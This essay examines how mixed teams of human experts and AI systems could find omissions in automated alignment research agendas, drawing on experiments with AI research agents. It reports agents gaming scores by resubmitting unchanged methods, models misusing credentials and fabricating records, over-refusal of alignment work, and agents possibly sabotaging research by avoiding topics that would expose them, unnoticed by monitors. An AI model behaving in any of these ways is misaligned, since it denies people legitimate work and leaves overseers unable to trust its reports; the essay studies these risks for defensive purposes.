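# Human-AI Hybrid Red Teams for Reviewing Automated Alignment Research Agendas

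## What automated alignment researchers study and what they leave out

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Its subjects range from everyday faults, such as a chatbot agreeing with whatever its user believes, to the possibility of scheming, in which a more capable system covertly pursues its own goal while appearing cooperative. AI companies have begun to hand part of this work to automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that work alone or in groups to propose, run and write up research with little human help.

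Every research programme has an agenda, meaning the set of questions it takes up and the priority it gives each. Some programmes write theirs down, while outsiders have to infer others from published work. Every agenda leaves questions out, and a missing question is an omission if it bears on whether an AI system is safe. One proposal is for hybrid red teams of human experts and AI systems to search agendas for omissions. How well that could work depends on how omissions arise.

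*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps research the safety of the next. At an early stage, people set the targets and broad directions, while agents optimise against metrics, build test environments and monitor model outputs. Later, the agents invent metrics and propose directions themselves, and the human role shrinks to something like that of a funding body reading its grantees' reports. The AAR experiments described below belong to the early stage.

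### How one programme works

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, is the most detailed public example. Its AARs run on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. They must find a way to train a known fault, such as a tendency to lie under pressure, out of a small open model.

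At the start of a run, four "librarian" agents search the web for earlier work, each in its own area: general safety training methods, methods aimed at the particular fault, the causes and measurement of that fault, and recent related work. They add each method as a short recipe to a survey that every later agent can read and extend.

Five AARs then work on the same fault in parallel. Each gets a briefing that defines the fault as a specific behaviour, lists the benchmarks (standard public tests) used for scoring, gives the untrained model's result on each one, and states the rules. The agent reads the survey, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. Before any training, it writes a mini-paper describing the method, the reasoning behind it, the data and the settings. The surrounding software freezes this text before there are any results, so the agent cannot later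 change its reasons to fit them.

A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that trains on benchmark data, copies behaviour from the AAR or another leading model, or uses a larger model to generate data. A second monitor compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. Approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then tests the trained model on data the agents aren't permitted to read, and returns only aggregate numbers. The result goes to a shared forum and leaderboard, where the other agents can see it and borrow the code. The agent begins its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes as its memory. It stops after 48 hours, or sooner if its scores level off.

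For each benchmark *b*, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training has closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that starts at 0.577 on a test of faithfulness to a source document and ends at 0.789 has closed about half the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any one benchmark at or below its starting point scores zero overall. The evaluator also disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

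The programme did well by this measure. Anthropic reports in its own summary of the study that the programme closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the best methods outscored one-shot proposals from experienced human researchers.

### Who set the agenda

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, rather than the agents, chose what to study. They picked ten alignment failures that were already widely studied and that a deployed model could plausibly show, and they assembled the benchmarks for each.

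| Failure | Behaviour the benchmarks score | What the unseen benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's stated belief | New dataset, pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | New family of disguises, new grader |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | A setting with tool use |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | A different set of text games |
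| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting demographics drive the content | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal data wrongly | A different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the real goal | Choices in a text adventure |
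| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The unseen benchmarks tested whether a fix generalises beyond the benchmarks used in training. Chen and colleagues required each one to probe the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that a fix for one need not help with the other. The deception tests cover only lying under pressure. The restriction is sensible for a study of generalisation, but a good score on those tests is no evidence about whether a model will lie when told to.

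The rules for admitting a benchmark further narrowed what could be studied. The untrained model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9, the test needed at least 25 usable items, and the evaluation had to finish in about half an hour. Each rule has a good practical reason, but together they exclude many failures. The score limit excludes rare failures, because a model that already scores above 0.9 has too little room to improve, and the time limit excludes failures that take long to appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harder failures may appear only during agentic work that lasts for days.

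One of the study's side experiments suggests that fixes can't be counted on to spread to neighbouring problems, which makes the benchmarks' omissions matter more. When a team of AARs optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the gap widened. Three teams each optimised against a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods barely changed scores on unseen refusal tests. Training against several benchmarks at once did generalise to new versions of the same mechanism, which is as far as the study tested.

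The choice of failures also matters more as the work moves closer to real products. In a further trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues caution that these results concern only ten failures and do not measure overall alignment. The study's title seems to have been narrowed in a similar way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title refers only to "well-characterized" failures.

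An earlier Anthropic experiment had the same division of labour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AARs study how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. People supplied the metric, "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a model trained on correct answers. The AARs reached 0.97, while two of the human authors had reached 0.23. Anthropic's plain-language account of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), acknowledges that the team chose this problem because it has one objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are far less neat.

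### How the search narrowed

The AARs could try almost any method on their assigned failures. They proposed 1,601 methods across all runs, but one family of methods dominated the proposals for each of the ten failures. The dominant family varied by failure. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

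Chen and colleagues tracked the diversity of proposals with Shannon entropy, which is highest when proposals are spread evenly over the known families of methods and zero when all of them fall in one. Averaged over the ten runs, diversity stayed at about half its maximum, drifting slightly downwards. In most individual runs, however, the agents settled on a single mechanism part-way through, while in those on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking they kept exploring to the end. Starting the five agents of a jailbreak team from five different human ideas widened the search at first, but the extra breadth disappeared within about 20 methods. Wen and colleagues also saw agents without assigned directions converge, but in their experiment distinct starting points kept the agents apart.

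This convergence may not be very worrying for the task at hand. Scores kept rising as diversity slipped, and the study found no correlation between the breadth of a search and its success. The agents also switched from plain fine-tuning to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty once the latter worked better. When Chen and colleagues added a filter that let through only proposals an AI judge found surprising, the winning methods became markedly more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. Convergence therefore seems to be a default of this set-up that its designers can change. The agents also converged on methods, and a programme can answer the right question with a narrow range of methods. The convergence is worth noting because of what it suggests about agents that will one day choose the questions too. If they follow the published literature as closely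 when choosing questions, their agendas will resemble existing ones.

### Errors and omissions

A reviewer can look for errors in a result by checking it. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor that read the full log of every attempt afterward and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

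A study's results don't show what it left untested. In this study's capability check, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures after training, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Every drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the check, but a sceptical reader can dispute that conclusion because the scores were reported. If the same training had made the models worse at translation, readers would have no score to dispute, because nobody tested translation, and every reported result would still be correct.

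Bowkis and colleagues divide the failures of automated alignment research differently. Some failures lie in a single output, such as a flawed experiment. Others arise when someone combines sound outputs into an overall safety assessment, an estimate, based on the whole body of research, of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. They imagine ten papers that each find the next system safe but all rest on the same unexamined theory of how such agents behave. Someone who counts these as ten independent findings will be far more reassured than they should be. An omission in the research is often a missing study that would have tested such a theory. Bowkis and colleagues touch on this in a footnote, which lists judging whether a body of research is broad enough as one of the tasks that people find hard to supervise.

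### Why questions go missing

The most obvious reason AARs may leave out a question is that it has no metric. Some failures are too new for anyone to have built a test, and others were too minor in weaker models to justify one, but either kind could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Without benchmarks, Chen and colleagues write, AARs have "nothing to hill-climb against". Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its summary and gives political bias as an example of something the study did not measure. Someone has to think of a failure before anyone can build the missing test, and people still seem to matter at that step. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how humans direct research agents, looked at benchmark creation in particular and found the human role pivotal in the ideation phase. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift from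 proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

Agents may neglect a line of work even when a metric for it exists, because the literature they read is about something else. Chen and colleagues attribute the uniformity of their sycophancy methods to the dominant published approach. But reading the literature may also improve agents' results. In one comparison, without internet access in either case, a prepared literature review raised the best sycophancy score from 20.7% to 29.4% of the gap closed. Each figure comes from a single run, and the authors treat them as only suggestive. If the effect is real, developers face a trade-off, because the literature that makes agents more productive probably also makes their methods more alike.

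The way people frame a task can shape what an automated researcher studies, and this is easy to mistake for the machine's own preference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, hardly features among the 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of one processor and 30 minutes, which people had set. Small differences in wording may also have large effects. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that chooses its own research questions, on new technologies and societal problems rather than alignment. A sentence or two told the system which area to work in, and across 13 trial runs during development, edits to that wording coincided with big changes in the subjects of its questions. There was no controlled comparison, so the runs cannot establish that the wording caused the changes, but they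 suggest that reviewers of an agenda should ask to see the instructions that produced it.

Finally, an agent might deliberately avoid a topic, for instance because research on it would expose the agent's own misbehaviour. Bowkis and colleagues list deliberate research sabotage as one way automated alignment could fail, but set it aside because their argument does not need it. Nothing in the Chen study points to deliberate avoidance, but its agents could not have dropped a failure because people had assigned the failures they studied. Agents could avoid topics once they propose research directions themselves. A monitor like the one Chen and colleagues used would be unlikely to notice, because it looks for illegitimate ways of raising a score, and leaving out an experiment does not raise a score.

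### Red teaming an agenda

A red team is a group that looks for faults in something its own side has built or planned. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s used it for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. In AI, red teaming usually means attacking a model. A US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found that the practice varied widely in its aims, teams and methods, and that its purpose was often vague.

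A red team can test a model by typing prompts, and if the model explains how to build a bomb, the flaw is obvious. A research agenda has no output that shows an omission this way. A reviewer who suspects one has to search the programme's work to confirm that the question is absent, then argue that it matters, often without an experiment that would settle the argument. Bowkis and colleagues propose a red-team exercise for automated alignment in which one side has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and the other side tries to catch them with AI help. This would measure how well reviewers find errors in the papers they are given, but not how well they notice missing research.

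Reviewers therefore need something to compare an agenda against. They can use an outside list, which is a set of questions that people or AI systems write without having seen the agenda. The list lets reviewers estimate coverage, the share of important questions that the programme has studied well enough to answer. No complete register of important questions exists, so the estimate can only be as good as the list.

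Feffer and colleagues report that people red-teaming models, when short of time, kept returning to the same kind of attack because it was easy to make it work, and left more difficult areas untouched. Teams reviewing research agendas could do the same. The easiest gaps to find in an agenda are those its authors have already admitted, like political bias in the Anthropic study, and a team could fill a respectable report with them without telling the programme anything new. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to settle, before an exercise starts, what blind spots the make-up of the team may bring. In the AAR studies, people framed the problem and AI agents did the searching, so a review team of only people or only AI agents risks sharing that group's blind spots.

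## The case for pairing human experts with AI reviewers

If people and AI systems have different blind spots, a team with both should overlook fewer questions. Google DeepMind made a general version of this argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. DeepMind expects people who rate a model's answers with help from an AI assistant to do best when the person and the assistant have complementary strengths, and claims that any well-designed form of assistance should let the team outperform either one alone.

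Researchers call that result synergy. It is a stricter standard than augmentation, in which the team beats only the unaided person. The difference matters for agenda reviews because if a hybrid team finds more omissions than its human members would alone, but no more than the AI would, including people raises the cost of the review without improving its coverage.

The case also depends heavily on the pairing being "well-designed". Google DeepMind warns of overreliance, in which a person accepts an AI system's wrong judgement when they would have done better alone. A rater who sees a persuasive explanation with each answer might defer every time. As an alternative to assistance, the company describes having people and AI systems judge the same items separately, then combining the results.

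Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried both approaches on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception and checking facts. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and compared them with the answers of AI models. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%. Adding that share to Sonnet's own accuracy gives the score of an ideal selector, one that picks the right answer whenever either side has it:

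$$0.653 + 0.127 = 0.780$$

People also complemented the models better than the models complemented each other. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 for human-model pairs, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

Capturing the gain proved much harder. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. An agenda review is easier at first because a team listing possible omissions can keep every question that either side raises, whereas someone judging a single item must decide which side to believe. The team faces the same selection problem later, when it has a long list and must decide which questions matter.

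The 12.7% figure may make the case for mixed teams look stronger than it is. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, which left room for people to correct the models. Their raters were also online workers judging items that had reference answers, whereas someone reviewing a research agenda has to think of a question that may not appear in the material.

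### Why judgement may be the scarce input

David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) gives a more specific reason to involve people. He argues that AI automates a research task quickly when its output is easy to verify, the task is well specified, feedback comes fast, training data is plentiful and the work draws on few fields. Running an experiment to a written specification meets these criteria well, and in March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months.

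Deciding what to study does badly on them. Africa distinguishes two parts of that work. Formalisation turns a vague worry into a precise question, for instance by defining deceptive alignment well enough that an evaluation would test the right thing. Strategic judgement includes setting research agendas and deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing. He thinks an AI system can produce twenty candidate formalisations, but that a person still has to judge which one captures the original worry. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as good at formalisation, with no step change in the 18 months to September 2027. Three of the five agendas he considered explicitly said that the right precise questions had not yet been found.

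If Africa is right, people are hardest to replace in the kind of work that an agenda review requires. This work also becomes more valuable as experiments get easier to run, because a badly chosen question can now waste many of them. Africa writes that the field "may need conceptual red-teaming" but doesn't say what that would involve.

Africa acknowledges that he has little evidence. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asks readers to tell him of any good benchmarks. On strategic judgement, his main evidence is that people who predict the automation of experiments haven't claimed that AI can also supply this judgement. He also allows that machines might be able to reach research taste by searching, in which case the human advantage could disappear quickly. His essay and the Shi study are not independent support for mixed teams, because he is a senior author on that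 study.

Africa mentions one concrete way AI systems could acquire blind spots. According to internal evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research. A model that refuses to work on a topic may well also leave it off a list of research questions, and nobody reading the list would see a refusal.

Another argument for human involvement would hold even if AI systems developed excellent taste. It comes from human-guided agentic research, a proposed field that would study how people can interpret and steer the work of autonomous agents. When agents explore an open question, their work splits into branches, and they have no test to show which branch has gone off course. An early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. A person who reads only the final paper can't tell which branches the agents dropped, or why. Even a very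 good researcher who works alone for months may drift from the original goal, so sensible employers check in on new staff.

The proposed remedy is for people to step in when agents choose between branches, as well as review the results. One objection is that researchers sometimes find a better goal by drifting from the original one, so a supervisor who keeps pulling the agents back could prevent a discovery. But the argument doesn't require people to overrule the agents often. It does suggest that agents should record the directions they rejected, and that reviewers should look at an agenda while there is still time to change it.

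### How a team could audit an agenda

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a hybrid red team on an alignment research agenda. Existing proposals and practices can, however, supply most of a procedure with six steps:

1. Human experts write an outside list before they see any AI suggestions.
2. AI systems from different developers write lists of their own.
3. An AI system compares the programme's output with the merged list and marks each question "covered" or "not covered".
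4. People check a sample of the "covered" verdicts.
5. The team ranks the gaps.
6. The programme answers each gap in writing.

Keeping the human and AI lists separate adapts Google DeepMind's idea of combining independent ratings. Ranking the gaps and requiring a response follow general red-teaming advice in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The use of several developers' models, the mapping and the spot check are adapted from experiments and investigations that had other purposes. The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is a convenient example of how these parts would work together.

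The human experts write down their own ideas first to protect their independence. An expert who starts from a fluent AI list of questions may just edit its wording instead of thinking of other questions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while committees that saw a few candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the suggestions may not account for the whole difference, but it is still a good reason for experts to go first.

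The experts should also come from more than one field. Alignment specialists will often know the agenda already, which makes it hard for them to write a list independent of it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to include policy experts, ethicists and people who know the setting in which a system will operate. They also suggest asking what a system must never be allowed to do, because the answers tend to reveal unstated assumptions. For the Anthropic programme, the experts could start with things a released model must never do, then work out what researchers would need to know to rule them out.

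Using models from several developers to produce the AI lists guards against the tendencies of any one model. The correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors suggests that this protection is real but limited. Africa reports that Google DeepMind researchers had a similar problem in their work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. They found that the members of their juries were too correlated. Each system should therefore work without seeing the others' lists, perhaps from a different starting brief, since distinct starting points kept the agents from converging in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. When the team merges the lists, it should record who proposed each question, because the overlap can later help estimate how many questions everyone missed.

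An AI system can map a research programme's work to an outside list of questions, which helps when the programme produces far more than a small team can read. For every question it marks as "covered", the AI system should cite the experiment that answers it, since a paper can mention a problem without studying it. Suppose the list for the Anthropic programme includes the question of whether a model will lie when a user tells it to. An AI system might mark this as covered because the programme includes deception tests, but the right verdict is "not covered" because those tests cover only lying under pressure.

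People check the "covered" verdicts because mistakes there are the hardest to notice later. If the AI system wrongly reports a gap, the team will look at it again when ranking, and the programme can object, but nobody looks again at a question it wrongly reports as covered.

A recent investigation suggests that such mistakes would be common. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability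 than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details and that some were wrong or overconfident.

A little arithmetic shows how many verdicts people would need to check. If a fraction *f* of the "covered" verdicts is false, a random sample of *n* verdicts from a long list contains at least one false verdict with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

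If 5% of the verdicts are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, but if only 1% are false, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These sample sizes are only right if the checker recognises every false verdict, which is difficult when the cited experiment is long and technical. A team might add checks on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, but it should keep those separate from the random sample, because mixing them would bias its estimate of the overall error rate.

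Ranking the gaps keeps the team from overwhelming the programme with minor ones. The missing translation test in the Chen study, for example, is a real gap but has little to do with safety. Members could first rank the gaps separately, stating for each one which decision about training or release a bad answer would change. If Africa is right about strategic judgement, human experts should have the final say at this stage, though an AI system could still argue for gaps they had dismissed.

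The written response protects against the most common failure, in which the programme thanks the team and carries on as before. Majumdar and colleagues want an organisation to track a red team's findings, set priorities, make changes and check that the changes haven't caused new problems, though they don't expect it to act on every risk. They regard red teaming without this follow-up as a performance. For a research agenda, the programme could accept a gap and name someone to study it, decline it with a reason, or point to work that the team overlooked. Reasons for declining are useful to the next team. If a programme declines a question in 2026 because no benchmark exists, a reviewer in 2027 can check whether one has become available.

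### What already exists

Red teams that attack models already combine people with automation. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on expanding this work while keeping human expertise at its centre. One of the workshop's topics is calibrating automated efforts against expert judgement, which is also the purpose of the spot check.

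OpenAI uses AI agents to find gaps in its own safety tests. Its *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor" agents, which are given a large amount of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes a task, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and making up replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding exposes a gap in the test suite, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a permanent test. This is close to finding an omission, because the suite lacked that test. But auditors depend on a model's responses, which a research agenda can't supply. They also can't find failures that appear only in later, more capable models, and research agendas are partly about such failures.

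Military intelligence offers a better precedent for red teaming ideas. Majumdar and colleagues write that after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israel set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, or "the opposite side", to challenge its analysts' prevailing assumptions. The unit examined the reasoning behind an assessment, as a team reviewing a research agenda would examine the reasoning behind the agenda.

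AI companies are best placed to give reviewers access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. This access would greatly help an agenda review, since much of a company's agenda may be visible only in internal plans and abandoned projects.

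Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Neither account mentions research priorities. METR could perhaps treat a neglected line of research as a matter of "practices", but neither account describes looking for one as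 part of its job.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the scope of each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that assessment. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, lists four questions for its team of six, all about whether models subvert attempts to align or control them. None of these scopes includes reviewing what OpenAI's alignment researchers choose to study.

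The fourth assessment, by the nonprofit Transluce, comes closest. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce says that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and OpenAI's description of the work includes their "coverage". A company could have good tests for every failure it knows about and still neglect research on why those failures occur, or on failures that no one can yet test for, though a missing test can reveal a missing research question. Transluce will review only a selection of the evaluations, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can publicly report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. Reviewers of a research agenda would need the same right, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the programme had never studied a question or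 the reviewers weren't allowed to see the work on it.

Reviewers would also need to talk freely to staff, who are likely to know which studies their colleagues proposed and dropped. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's assessors can't access its internal Slack messages, she said, and only two of the four groups seem able to speak to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

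## The case for leaving the review to AI systems

Human experts are the slow and expensive part of the procedure above. The best evidence that a review could work without them comes from a contest Chen and colleagues held between their agents and 28 experienced alignment researchers.

### Agents against experienced researchers

The 28 researchers had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years. Each had also written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They chose the failure they felt most confident of fixing and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, including its objective and data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every submission. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented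 each idea, trained the target model with three random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, pulling ahead after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general capabilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to pull ahead.

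The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. At those rates, five agents running for 6.4 hours would cost $128, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the cost of the processors that train the models. Wen and colleagues include computing in their estimate of about $22 an hour for each of their own agents. At that rate, the five agents would cost about $700.

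Chen and colleagues also tested one argument for keeping people involved, that their job is to point the agents in the right direction. They compared 30 fresh runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first and then improve on it, but they could abandon it if, after a fair trial, something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

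Giving a team several human ideas at once didn't help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers ran three kinds of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one, and teams whose five agents each had a different one. The teams with no human idea scored highest, but the differences were all within the margin of error.

The earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues had the opposite result. Nine agents with distinct directions improved much faster than nine without them and ended with a better score. The kind of direction may explain the difference. According to Anthropic, these agents received deliberately vague suggestions, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings) or reweighting the training data, whereas the agents in the later study received finished proposals. Wen's team also had Claude write a large pool of specific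 ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with those. Vague suggestions may therefore help where detailed plans do not, although the two studies also used different tasks and models. This only modestly supports using human experts, since an AI coordinator could probably make suggestions as simple as reweighting the data.

### Originality without a human

AI reviewers need not stick to the familiar questions in the literature. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to filter for surprising proposals in tests on sycophancy and power seeking. The model searched the web for earlier work, rated how surprising each proposed method was on a scale from 1 to 100, and accepted only those above 60. Scores of 61 to 80 are for combinations or components that most researchers would not think to try. An agent whose proposal was rejected could submit others without limit.

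| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, no gatekeeper | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with gatekeeper | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Effect of the gatekeeper on the benchmark score | Higher | About the same |
| Effect of the gatekeeper on the behavioural audit | Worse | Much better |

The human ideas were no more novel than what the agents produced by default. The novelty ratings are somewhat suspect because the raters were all Claude models, and one of them had to approve a method before it could enter the search. Even so, the agents moved beyond their default ideas without a person suggesting a direction. An agenda review could use the same kind of screening, with an AI judge that would reject any question proposed as missing from the agenda if it was already familiar, and request another.

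It is less clear that the resulting questions would be worth asking. On the sycophancy benchmarks, the novel method beat the default one. In the audit, where another AI system makes up scenarios to provoke sycophancy, it did worse than the default and only slightly better than the untrained model. The researchers could discover this because they had a second test, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an unfamiliar research question matters.

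### Forecasting unknown failures

Chen and colleagues also propose looking for omissions more directly, by training a model on the record of earlier AI models to forecast new or rare failures. For each generation, the forecaster's input would cover how developers trained the model, what it could do and which failures its predecessors had shown. The forecaster would predict the next generation's failures, and the developers could check its predictions against what happened. Once trained, it could flag risky training data before anyone used it and help developers decide which possible failures to test for first.

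Reviewers could compare these forecasts with a research agenda and flag any likely failure that the programme had no plans to study as a possible omission. The paper also proposes a second tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. With both tools, AI systems could in principle predict a failure, build the benchmark for it and search for a fix, with no human expert at any stage. The forecaster would also have a track record, which a panel of experts usually lacks. Its developers could withhold the most recent generation from its training data and count how many of that generation's failures it predicts.

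Nobody appears to have built this forecaster, and its training data would have a serious flaw. The historical record contains only the failures that someone noticed. If there are no false reports, then for any type of failure

$$P(\text{recorded}) = P(\text{occurs}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{occurs})$$

Suppose a failure occurs in half of all model generations, but testers notice it only one time in ten. It will appear in the records of 5% of generations, and a forecaster that fits those records perfectly will give it a probability of 5%, ranking it below a harmless quirk that occurs in a fifth of generations and that testers always notice. The forecaster would thus underestimate the failures that past testers tended to miss, and checking it against a hidden generation would not reveal the problem, because the hidden records have the same gaps. Scheming is the worst case, since a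 model that schemes successfully leaves no recorded failure to learn from.

The forecaster would also predict only how models misbehave. An agenda can have other omissions, such as failing to test a theory that ten reassuring papers all rely on.

### Limits of the human comparison

Chen and colleagues do not treat their result as a direct comparison between people and agents, mainly because the people, unlike the agents, never learned how their proposals scored and could not revise them. This matters a lot when a method that damages general capabilities scores zero, because a researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

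The deception results suggest that iteration explains much of the gap. The best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training a model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure, and differed mainly in their refinements. The agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, against an average of 20% for the human proposals, but this compares the best methods from long searches with typical human ideas. Anthropic describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human proposal.

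Luck also inflates the agents' lead, because their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and the noise in their scores followed a normal distribution, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. People submitted only about four ideas per failure, and the best of four would be about one standard deviation too high. Noise can't explain all of the agents' success, since their winning methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The paper adds that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who may have better resources and more time.

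In the experiment on human directions, both groups of agents began by reading the same literature, nearly all of it presumably by human researchers. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison therefore tests whether one more human idea helps agents that have already read the work of hundreds of other people, or at least a good survey of it, rather than whether human ideas help at all.

A much bigger limitation is that people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. Every experiment in the study varied the method for solving a given problem. The agents never tried to identify missing problems, which a reviewer of a research agenda has to do. The authors suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. The results are strong evidence against paying experts to suggest training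 methods for a problem that already has good benchmarks, but very weak evidence against paying them to review an agenda.

### Can AI systems choose the problems?

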